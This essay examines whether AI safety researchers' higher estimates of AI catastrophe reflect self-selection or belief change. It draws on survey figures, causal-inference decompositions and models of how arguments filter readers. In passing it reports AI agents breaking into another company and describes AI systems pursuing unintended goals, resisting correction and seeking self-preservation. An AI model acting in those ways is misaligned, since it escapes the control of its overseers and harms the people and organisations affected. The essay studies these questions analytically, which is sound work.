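# Are AI safety researchers worried because of their work, or did worried people choose the work?

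## What AI safety researchers and other AI researchers say about the risk

An AI safety researcher is someone whose job is to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do. The core of the field is alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intended rather than similar goals that training happened to reward. Other safety researchers test new models for dangerous abilities or design safeguards that should hold even when a model misbehaves. Most AI researchers instead build systems, study why they work, or apply them to problems such as translation.

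Much of the argument between the two groups is about risk estimates. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, informally called "p(doom)". These estimates are judgements, because there are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk, the way an insurer can for house fires. Two people who have read the same papers can therefore arrive at very different figures.

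AI safety researchers tend to give higher estimates of the risk than other AI researchers do. One possible explanation is belief change, in which the work itself, or the arguments people meet through it, raised their estimates. Another is selection, in which people who were already worried were more likely to take the jobs, stay in them or answer the surveys, and nobody's view changed. Both may be true, even of the same researcher.

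### The surveys and their questions

Surveys of risk estimates usually report both a median and a mean, which can differ widely. If seven researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 70%, the median (the middle answer) is 5%. The mean (the sum divided by seven) is 16%, because the 70% answer adds more to the sum than the other six combined. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean depends heavily on how many very worried people are in the group and how worried they are.

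AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its autumn 2023 survey drew 2,778 respondents who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity, or disempower it in a way that was "similarly permanent and severe". The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), who used them as a human benchmark for chatbots in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

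AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same general question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10%, and 26% were at least 25%. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the lower quartile as 1%, so a quarter of these researchers think the risk is about 1% or lower.

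No survey of AI safety researchers, who are far fewer, is that large. The most recent figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk. The organisers polled attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The median answer to "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

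An older survey came closer to sampling rank-and-file researchers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI itself. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies. The survey asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been, not how likely extinction was. The median estimate was 20% and the mean roughly 30% for this happening because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". For it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean roughly 40%.

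| Who answered | When | Answers | What the question covered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues | Autumn 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| Authors at six AI venues | December 2024 | 1,489 over three wordings | Same (averages are for the general wording) | 10% | 18.3% |
| Attendees of an AI safety and existential risk summit | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
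| Researchers on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | 44 | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems do not do what was intended | 30% | about 40% |

One more figure turns up often in this debate, usually as a rebuttal: only 3% of AI researchers worry about existential risk. It comes from University College London, where O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a survey of authors of AI preprints. They wrote to 99,516 people in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They never asked for a probability. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use came top with 10.6%. Existential risk got 3.4% in the full table that Karanam, who did most of the sorting, published in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

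A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still name disinformation, which is already here, as their greatest worry. The category is also narrow, since "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately. Together the four cover at most 10.4% of answers, because a single answer could fall under as many as three headings. The London figure is good evidence that the field's priorities are nearer harms, but it can't be compared with a median of 10%.

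O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking researchers for the probability of catastrophe treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. This is a fair reason to distrust any of these numbers as a measure of the actual danger, but it does less to explain why two groups gave different answers when both were asked this kind of question.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions

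The summit's question does not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count towards the total even if no AI system were involved. Attendees' comments are mostly about AI and what "disempowerment" means, so AI probably makes up most of the 25%, but nobody asked them how much of it they attributed to AI.

The definition of the outcome is looser too. AI Impacts counted disempowerment only if it was "similarly permanent and severe", meaning on a par with extinction. At the summit any permanent disempowerment counted, and one attendee put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a good deal more likely and not necessarily bad. Bensinger's wording was looser still. One of his respondents answered 50% to the question about AI systems not doing what was intended, but added that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15%.

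AI Impacts tested how much wording affects answers by giving different versions of its questions to random subsets of respondents. In 2023 the share who put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version. Wording affected forecasts of dates even more. Respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. A difference of a few percentage points between two surveys with different questions therefore means very little. Phrasing could explain part of a difference between 10% and 25%, but it is less likely to explain all of it.

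By contrast, the difference in time horizon alone should have led the AI authors to give the higher number, because the summit question stops at 2100 and the general AI Impacts question has no end date. But the date seems to matter little to them. When AI Impacts limited the question to the next hundred years in 2023, the median answer was again 5%, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, which mistakenly calls the figure a mean.

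Timing may explain part of the gap between the latest AI Impacts survey and the summit poll, which came fourteen months later, because AI researchers' views were already changing. Such changes are easier to compare in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), than in percentage points, because going from 1% to 2% doubles a risk while going from 50% to 51% barely alters it. A probability of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, 10% has −2.20 and 25% has −1.10. The summit median of 25% is therefore 1.10 above the AI authors' December 2024 median of 10%, which means the odds are three times as high. The AI authors' median had risen by 0.75, from 5% to 10%, in little more than a year. Another rise of that size by February 2026 would have closed about two thirds of the gap.

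I would not lean on that calculation very far.

Respondents favour round numbers, so a median can rise from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. The mean over the same period rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. There is little newer evidence. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. The sample is small, and calling a risk plausible is a much weaker claim than giving it a particular probability. Still, AI researchers in general may well be more worried now than the December 2024 figures suggest.

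### Who was in the room

The choice of people can matter more than all of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered a close copy of the AI Impacts question before the event began. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, roughly double the summit's median. Some of the difference from the AI authors' 5% may come from having the audience pick from ranges, from an added phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded", or from two more years of progress in AI. But the simplest explanation is that people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction don't represent any wider group.

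The summit has the same problem in a milder form. The organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and warned readers that such a group leans towards those who have already decided the danger deserves their time. Some attendees worked in advocacy or policy, and leaders' estimates may differ from those of the researchers under them. The AI Impacts sample probably includes some safety researchers, since they publish at the same conferences. It probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which, as Portfolio notes, publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Only about one in ten of the people it invited replied.

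### How far safety researchers disagree with each other

Safety researchers' answers vary widely, which a single median doesn't show. At the summit they ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. In Bensinger's survey they ran from about 2% to 98%. Bensinger, an insider, had overestimated how worried his colleagues were. Some years earlier, he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question. In his survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did.

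Individual statements from 2026 vary just as much and are hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a date. It also says that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Scripps News that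 the most likely outcome is that everyone dies (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

Hubinger's 10% is more alarming than it looks beside the summit's 25%, because it covers ten years instead of seventy-four and leaves out disempowerment. Williams's 70% depends on a condition that may not hold. An average of these figures would have no clear meaning, and people who give such figures in public are unlikely to be typical. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented. Safety work does not guarantee a high estimate. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist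 at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and contrasted this with religious kinds of argument.

### What is left of the gap

The direction of the difference holds up. Safety researchers gave higher estimates in 2021 and safety leaders gave higher estimates in 2026. The one feature of the questions that should clearly have raised the AI authors' estimates, the lack of an end date, did not bring them up to the same level. The size of the difference is much less certain. The raw medians show a threefold difference in odds, but the all-causes question, the looser outcome and the fourteen months between the surveys could each account for part of it.

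The difference is also larger among the lower answers. The upper quartile was 50% for the summit and 25% for the AI authors, so the odds again differ by a factor of three. The lower quartiles were 14% and 1%, and there the odds differ by a factor of about sixteen. More than a quarter of the AI authors gave an answer at least as high as the typical summit attendee's. But a quarter of the AI authors said 1% or less, and nobody at the summit went below 5%. Non-AI risks would have to be large to raise many 1% answers to 5% or more.

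Some of that may be specific to the summit, since 8 of the 19 researchers in Bensinger's comparison gave 10% or less and at least one of his respondents answered 2%. But people who think the risk is negligible are clearly rarer among those who work on it. Such people may never have applied, or they may have started out thinking the risk was 1% and changed their minds.

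## Why one survey cannot separate selection from belief change

Safety researchers would give the same survey answers today whether worry led them to the work or the work made them worried. A survey records what they and other AI researchers think now. Explaining the difference between the two groups also requires knowing what the safety researchers would think if they had never entered the field, and even they can only guess at that.

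### The missing number

In principle every AI researcher has two risk estimates. Y₁ is the one they would give today if they had worked in AI safety, and Y₀ is the one they would give today if they had not. Let D = 1 for people who entered the field and D = 0 for people who did not, and let E[ ] stand for an average over a group. The observed gap then splits into two parts:

E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0] = (E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=1]) + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

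The left-hand side is the gap in a survey, the average estimate inside the field minus the average estimate outside it. The first bracket is belief change, the average effect of the work on those who do it. It compares what people in the field think with what they would have thought if they had never entered. The second bracket is selection, the gap there would have been between the two groups if the people in the field had never entered it.

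Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, derived almost the same equation for the case where a cause has the same effect on everyone. The version above, which lets the effect vary from person to person, appears in Angrist and Pischke's 2009 econometrics textbook, as *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) notes.

E[Y₀ | D=1], the average estimate entrants would have given had they done something else, determines how the gap divides between selection and belief change. But it appears in both brackets with opposite signs, so it cancels and the gap doesn't depend on it. Suppose safety researchers average 25% and other researchers 5%. If the safety researchers would have averaged 5% in other work, all 20 points are belief change. If they would have averaged 25%, all 20 are selection. If they would have averaged 35%, selection added 30 points and the work lowered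 their average by 10.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, and a bigger survey doesn't change that. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, the economist Cunningham compares the missing outcome to a unicorn rather than lost car keys, because the keys exist somewhere. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that without random assignment the selection term can be arbitrarily large, especially when the outcome has no upper or lower limit. Risk estimates must fall between 0% and 100%, but that range is too wide to narrow down the size of the selection term.

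A gap between two groups can even point in the opposite direction from the effect. In an invented example of Cunningham's, a doctor with perfect foresight puts five of ten COVID patients on ventilators. Those five live 0.4 years less, on average, than the other five, even though the ventilators add an average of 4.4 years to their lives. They were so ill that without ventilators they would have lived 4.8 years less than the others, and 4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4.

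### Two histories with the same survey result

Imagine 10,000 machine learning researchers. Of these, 1,000 put the risk at 30% and 9,000 put it at 2%, so the mean is 4.8%. Some of them then go into AI safety.

In case A, 4% of the worried researchers and 0.1% of the rest enter the field. That makes 40 worried entrants and 9 unworried ones, and nobody changes their mind afterwards. In case B, worry has nothing to do with who enters. The field takes 1% of everyone, which makes 10 worried entrants and 90 unworried ones, and the work then moves 72 of those 90 from 2% to 30%.

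| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entrants | 49 | 100 |
| Entrants' mean before entering | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| Entrants' mean now | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Share of entrants now at 30% | 82% | 82% |
| Mean now of those who never entered | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gap now, in percentage points | 20.2 | 20.2 |

The gap comes entirely from selection in case A and entirely from belief change in case B. The survey results are practically identical, including the share of entrants giving each answer, so medians or quartiles wouldn't distinguish the cases either. The field is twice as large in case B, but its size doesn't help, because doubling both entry rates in case A would produce 98 entrants with the same spread of answers.

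The two cases differ in the mean estimate before people enter the field. A baseline, meaning an estimate recorded before a person entered, therefore tells them apart. Baselines for safety researchers are rare. According to a comment on the forum post *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field Building Insights*, the organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of short research events, surveyed participants' attitudes before and after. Those surveys cover only a short event, though, not a career.

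Without a baseline, a survey can show that concern and knowledge of AI safety go together, but not which came first. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a one-off survey of AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with concepts like this. Learning the concepts may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation.

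Researchers also influence one another. Worried people may seek out worried colleagues, and colleagues may make each other more worried. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that data on who knows whom cannot in general separate these two effects without strong assumptions. Finding that safety researchers who share an office also share a risk estimate is therefore poor evidence for either explanation.

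Even with a baseline, the result depends on when the baseline was taken. Suppose the 1,000 worried people in case A arrived at their 30% as students, after hearing the field's arguments, and applied for jobs years later. A baseline from their first day at work would show no change, so the gap would look like selection, whereas one from before they heard the arguments would show a large change. Both results would be right. Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative, and never taking the job is a different alternative from never hearing the arguments.

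### When everyone's views are moving

Comparing people with their own past can also mislead because of period effects, in which events shift everyone's views at once. Suppose a new AI model alarms the whole profession, and estimates rise from 5% to 10% both inside and outside the field. A researcher who joined the field the year before notices that their estimate has doubled and attributes the change to the work, although their old colleagues in machine translation have doubled theirs too.

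The assumption that fails here is what Holland calls temporal stability, meaning that the outcome would not have changed without the cause. In his example, someone flicks a switch and a light comes on. It is reasonable to conclude that the switch turned it on, unless the light had already been going on and off by itself.

The median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers doubled between 2023 and 2024, and most respondents were not safety researchers. If someone took a safety job in 2023 and their estimate also doubled, it could easily have doubled without the job.

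The events of 2026 make this problem more pressing. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article says people who predict catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years. Their fears then reached the wider public within about two months, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The L.A. Times reported that anxiety about AI reached "new highs" in the September week when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This suggests that the unease extends beyond the safety field, though it isn't an estimate of risk.

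Statements from inside the field in those weeks are therefore hard to interpret. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If his estimate has risen, the cause could be his own research, public news, or both.

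The usual repair is to subtract the change among people who did not enter. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, give the standard formula:

effect of the work = (entrants now − entrants before) − (others now − others before)

In the example of the alarming new model, the formula gives (10 − 5) − (10 − 5) = 0, which is correct. The formula depends on an assumption economists call parallel trends, which is that without the work, the entrants' average would have changed by the same amount as everyone else's.

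That assumption is doubtful for safety researchers, because the same event can change a person's estimate and their job. Suppose somebody reads an incident report, raises their estimate from 5% to 20% and applies for a safety job a month later. If their baseline was measured before the report, the increase looks like an effect of the job. If it was measured the week they applied and their alarm later fades, the job seems to have reassured them. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) makes the general point that if such temporary shocks influence who enters, parallel trends can hold only under strong restrictions on how the outcome moves over time.

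The effects of news and work also cannot be cleanly separated. Safety researchers may react more strongly to an incident because their job requires them to read the technical reports. The additional reaction is then an effect of the work, even though the incident was public.

### The shares depend on the scale

Suppose outsiders put the risk at 5%, the AI authors' median in 2023. Suppose also that entrants put it at 15% before entering and at 25% now, and that nobody else's views have moved. For simplicity, assume everyone in a group gives the same answer. Measured in percentage points, selection explains 10 of the 20 points, or half the gap between entrants and outsiders.

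In log-odds the three figures are −2.94, −1.73 and −1.10. Selection accounts for 1.21 of the total gap of 1.85, or about two thirds. The odds are more than three times as high for new entrants as for outsiders, but they did not quite double between entry and now. Selection's share of the gap is different here only because the scale has changed.

Each scale suits a different question. Log-odds suit questions about evidence, because under Bayes' rule evidence of a given strength moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount, wherever they started. Percentage points suit questions about consequences, since a rise from 15% to 25% adds as much expected harm as a rise from 45% to 55%. Log-odds are also harder to use in practice, because some of the AI authors answered 0%, which has log-odds of minus infinity. An analyst has to replace those answers with a small number, and 0.1% (log-odds −6.9) gives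 a noticeably different average from 0.01% (−9.2).

If there is also a period effect, the choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. For example, the outsiders might rise from 5% to 10% while the entrants go from 15% to 25%, as before. In percentage points, the entrants rose by 10 and the outsiders by 5, so the work added 5. In log-odds, the entrants rose by 0.64 and the outsiders by 0.75, so the work made the entrants slightly less worried than they would have been. The results differ because, without the work, the entrants would have reached 20% if they had shared the outsiders' rise in points, but about 27% if they had shared it in log-odds.

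Roth and Sant'Anna showed that parallel trends hold on every scale essentially only if entry is as good as random, if the estimates people would give without the work are stable over time, or if the population is a mixture of people of those two kinds. Entry to AI safety is unlikely to be random, and AI researchers' estimates have been rising. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of difference-in-differences methods, says that the choice of scale will probably matter in most settings where researchers use them, with random assignment the main exception. Anyone who reports that selection explains some percentage of the gap should therefore name the scale, and preferably give the result on both scales.

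### When the arguments move some people more than others

In Case B, the work persuaded 72 of the 90 unworried entrants, but it would persuade four fifths of unworried researchers in general only if the entrants were as easy to persuade as the rest. Suppose instead that the arguments would move only 900 of the 9,000 unworried researchers, and that these 900 are also more drawn to the field. Of them, 72 enter, along with 18 of the other 8,100. The 10 worried entrants are the same as before.

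Every measurement is the same as in case B. The entrants start at 4.8% and end at 25%, and the people outside stay at 4.8%. A study with baselines and a comparison group would correctly find that the work raised the entrants' estimates by about 20 points. But if all 10,000 researchers did the work, their mean would rise to 7.3%, compared with 25% in the original case B.

Cunningham calls this pattern "sorting on treatment gains". His perfect doctor gave ventilators only to patients who would benefit, so their gain of 4.4 years is a poor guide to the effect on the other five, whose lives ventilators would have shortened by an average of 3.2 years.

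The split between selection and belief change is also no longer unique. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* shows that an analyst can equally well start from the effect the cause would have on the people who did not get it, and attribute the remainder to differences between the groups. For the 900 persuadable researchers, this assigns about 2 of the 20 points to the work and about 18 to who entered, whereas the original formula assigns all 20 to the work. The original formula explains why these researchers are worried today. The alternative is closer to what an AI researcher outside the field would want to know, which is whether doing the work would change their mind.

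## Who enters the field, who leaves and who answers surveys

Case A, in which selection produced the whole gap, required worried researchers to be forty times as likely as their colleagues to go into AI safety. A difference that large would be hard to believe if it came from a single decision, but most people enter the field through several decisions, and the differences multiply. If worried people are 3.4 times as likely as others to take each of three steps (taking an introductory course, going from the course to a fellowship, and going from the fellowship to a job), they are about 39 times as likely to end up in the field.

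### Ways into the field

Newcomers typically start with a course or reading group on the main arguments for thinking advanced AI is dangerous. They often then do a fellowship, a few months of research under a mentor. University effective altruism groups also send people into these courses and fellowships. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the movement's growing focus on AI as a threat to humanity on a par with nuclear weapons. Others already work at an AI company and move from building models to testing them or making them safer.

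None of these routes requires a particular risk estimate, but they probably favor worried people to different degrees. Students choose whether to take a course, and few people spend their evenings studying a danger they think is imaginary. Fellowship programs have to choose among applicants, and an obvious question is what they have read about AI safety and why they want to work on it. An applicant who puts the risk at 1% and answers honestly can look weaker than an equally skilled one who puts it at 30%. Transfers within a company probably depend on worry the least, because the manager of a testing team needs people who write good tests, and the technical problems can interest someone who expects no catastrophe.

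Effective altruism groups are harder to classify, because a student may join one to learn about malaria charities, first hear the arguments about AI risk there, and apply for a fellowship a year later. Whether that student's worry counts as selection or belief change again depends on when their beliefs are first measured.

All of this is inference from how the routes work. Records of what applicants believed when they applied would be much better evidence, but few are public.

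In *Chris_Leong's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, Chris_Leong argued that organisations which forecast AI progress or test models need to be more careful about whom they hire. Chris_Leong was complaining about three people at one such organisation, and feared that less worried staff would use what they had learned to profit from the AI boom and speed it up. Chris_Leong also wanted these organisations to employ people with a range of views, to counter bias. The two aims are hard to reconcile, because an employer who fears that unworried recruits will leave for an AI company has a reason to prefer worried candidates. Hiring on that basis would raise the organisation's average risk estimate without anyone there changing their mind.

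### Why the best-read people tend to be believers

Readers can sort themselves in much the same way before they apply for anything. The economist Philip Trammell explained how in an essay quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. People who defend a surprising claim often point out that nearly everyone who has studied it closely believes it. Trammell replies that this can happen even if the later arguments persuade nobody.

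In his model, how compelling an argument seems to a person equals its true strength plus a random error that averages zero across people. Those who find the first round of arguments compelling enough go on to the second, and the others turn to other things. The second round therefore reaches mostly people who liked the first, some of them only because their error was positive.

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers read an introductory essay on AI risk, and it leaves 300 of them persuaded. Then 90% of the persuaded and 10% of the rest read a longer paper. That gives the paper 270 persuaded readers and 70 unpersuaded ones, so 79% of its readers are persuaded. If the same proportions of those readers go on to read a book, it has 243 persuaded readers and 7 unpersuaded ones, so the share rises to 97%, even though nobody has changed their mind since the essay.

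The odds that a reader believes the claim start at 3 to 7. Each stage multiplies them by 90/10, or 9, so they rise to 27 to 7 and then to 243 to 7, which is about 97%. I made up that ratio for the example, and the result depends heavily on it. If 60% of the persuaded and 40% of the rest read on each time, the ratio is only 1.5, and believers go from 30% of readers to 39% and then 49%.

The example also involves belief change, though. If the 300 were unworried before they opened the essay, then it changed their minds on first contact with the arguments. The selection was in who went on reading. Someone who asked only the 250 people who finished the book whether it had convinced them would miss the essay's effect.

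Trammell thinks the effect is more worrying when the case for a claim is a long chain of steps that each seem plausible. Suppose the argument has five steps, and at each step one in five of the people still following it finds something wrong and leaves. Of 1,000 people, 200 leave at the first step, then 160, 128, 102 and 82, so about 328 accept the conclusion. Sceptics outnumber believers by two to one, but they don't agree about what is wrong, and four out of five people who considered a given step disagree with the sceptics who objected to it. A believer who debates the sceptics one at a time will therefore find that most informed people reject each objection, and will conclude that the argument is secure.

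Trammell's model fits the argument for AI catastrophe well, since that argument has several steps: that people will build AI systems far more capable than themselves, that those systems may pursue goals nobody intended, that people won't be able to correct them in time, and that the result would be permanent. But a sound argument with that many steps would also lose people at each one. Under the model, agreement among the best-read people is weak evidence that a claim is true, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

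Raemon, a regular LessWrong contributor, responded that he had held back from accepting the arguments because a clever case can be convincing and wrong. Reading the critics changed his mind over about four years, because they seemed to him not to understand or address the main points. The quality of objections is a better test than the number of people who agree, but the same selection affects it. The people best able to write a good rebuttal may have been among the 700 who stopped after the introductory essay, and people who have stopped reading rarely write careful replies. Noosphere89 made a similar point to him, saying that bad replies from critics are some evidence, but that selection this strong limits how much anyone can learn from arguments.

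Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that people hear arguments in sequence and stop at the first bad one. He thought they were more likely to engage with all of them at different rates and get fed up with the whole subject. He didn't think this would change the result much, and he is right if people who are less persuaded get fed up sooner.

### The arguments are selected too

The forecaster Nuño Sempere says that the arguments are also selected, not just the people who read them, because organisations look for arguments on one side of the question and spread the ones they find.

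This matters because it would affect even a perfectly open-minded reader. Suppose there are ten good considerations in favour of a high risk and ten equally good ones against it, and each should multiply or divide the reader's odds by 1.5. A reader who met all twenty would end up where they began. Now suppose several organisations employ people to find and write up the considerations in favour, while nobody has the job of finding the ones against, so the reader meets eight in favour and two against. The odds go up by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. A reader who started at 5% ends at 37%, even though they correctly weighed everything they read.

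In that example the work or the reading raised the estimate, so the change counts as belief change. The example also shows that belief change differs from learning.

The tweets that Noosphere89 quotes from a writer called 1a3orn connect this to Trammell's filter. A weak early stage of an argument drives off critics, so the later stages attract fewer objections. 1a3orn compares this to the advance-fee scam, in which an implausible opening email helps the scammer by putting off people who would have become suspicious later. In the reading example, 700 unpersuaded people could criticise the essay but only 7 could criticise the book. 1a3orn thought that belief systems would tend to end up this way whether or not anyone in them intended it.

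How easily the filter works also depends on the kind of argument. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, says effective altruists underestimate how qualitative the arguments for these concerns are and how dangerous that is when combined with selection. Where a calculation or an experiment can settle a question, a wrong argument tends to fail whoever reads it. The case for AI catastrophe has relied much more on judgement, so Trammell's random error can have a larger effect, although experiments on current models have been adding firmer evidence.

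One reasonable objection to the claim that nobody is looking for the other side's arguments is that AI companies have much more money than AI safety organisations and would benefit greatly from a convincing case that their products are safe. If such a case existed, one might expect to have heard it by now. But a company can keep building without refuting anybody, and a researcher who thinks the whole subject is a distraction has little reason to spend a year on a detailed rebuttal. The effort on each side is probably unequal, but I doubt it is as lopsided as eight to two.

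### Who is missing from the comparison group

Selection also affects the group that safety researchers are compared with. Computer science students who expect AI to end in disaster may decide not to build it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 students put the risk at 30% and the rest at 2%, as in case A, and half of the worried ones go into medicine or climate science instead. The mean estimate among those who become AI researchers falls from 4.8% to 3.5%. This widens the gap between them and safety researchers, even though the safety field hasn't changed.

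*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists a related limitation of expert surveys, which is that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Optimistic researchers do not always give low risk estimates, however. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

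When people move into AI safety from another field, they change that field's average more if the field is small. In case A the entrants barely lowered the average of the much larger group they left. But people also compare safety researchers with professional forecasters, a much smaller group. Suppose there are 100 forecasters, of whom 10 put the risk at 30% and 90 put it at 2%. If 8 of the worried ones take jobs in AI safety, the mean of the remaining 92 drops from 4.8% to 2.6%. In a later survey, forecasters, who have no stake in the matter, would on average put the risk at about half their profession's earlier figure, because most of the worried ones would now be counted as safety researchers.

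### Who leaves

Departures from the field can also make it look as if the work makes people more worried. Suppose 100 people enter AI safety, all putting the risk at 20%. Over some years, the work moves half of them to 30% and half to 10%, so the average stays at 20%. Then 60% of those who became less worried leave, perhaps because the job no longer seems so important, and so do 10% of those who became more worried. The 65 who remain put the risk at about 24% on average.

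That leaves 20 people at 10% and 45 people at 30%. Their mean is (20 × 10 + 45 × 30)/65, or about 24%. The 35 who left average about 13%. If asked how their views had changed since they joined, most of the remaining 65 would truthfully say that they had become more worried. But it would be wrong to conclude from this that the work makes people in general more worried.

The best-known departures don't fit the example's assumption that calmer people are more likely to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024. Leike had co-led its team working on how to align superhuman AI, and he complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, SMARTmania reports. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither of the companies he had worked for was acting responsibly,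 according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). If people like this are typical of those who leave, the example has to be reversed. With 60% of the more worried and 10% of the less worried leaving, the mean of those who stay is about 16%, and a survey would understate how much the work worries people.

Most of these people left a company but stayed in the field. Leike went to Anthropic to do alignment research, Kokotajlo went on to write about the dangers of superintelligence, and Ladish runs Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the interviews he appears in. A survey of everyone who works on AI safety would still include them, but a survey of OpenAI staff would leave them out and show less worry on average than before the departures. Such moves may help explain why safety researchers at different organisations give different estimates, but they explain little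 of the gap between the field and everyone else.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage of building a language model in which it learns from an enormous amount of text, so he wasn't an AI safety researcher in the sense used here. His resignation took a worried person out of the comparison group, as with the students who choose medicine.

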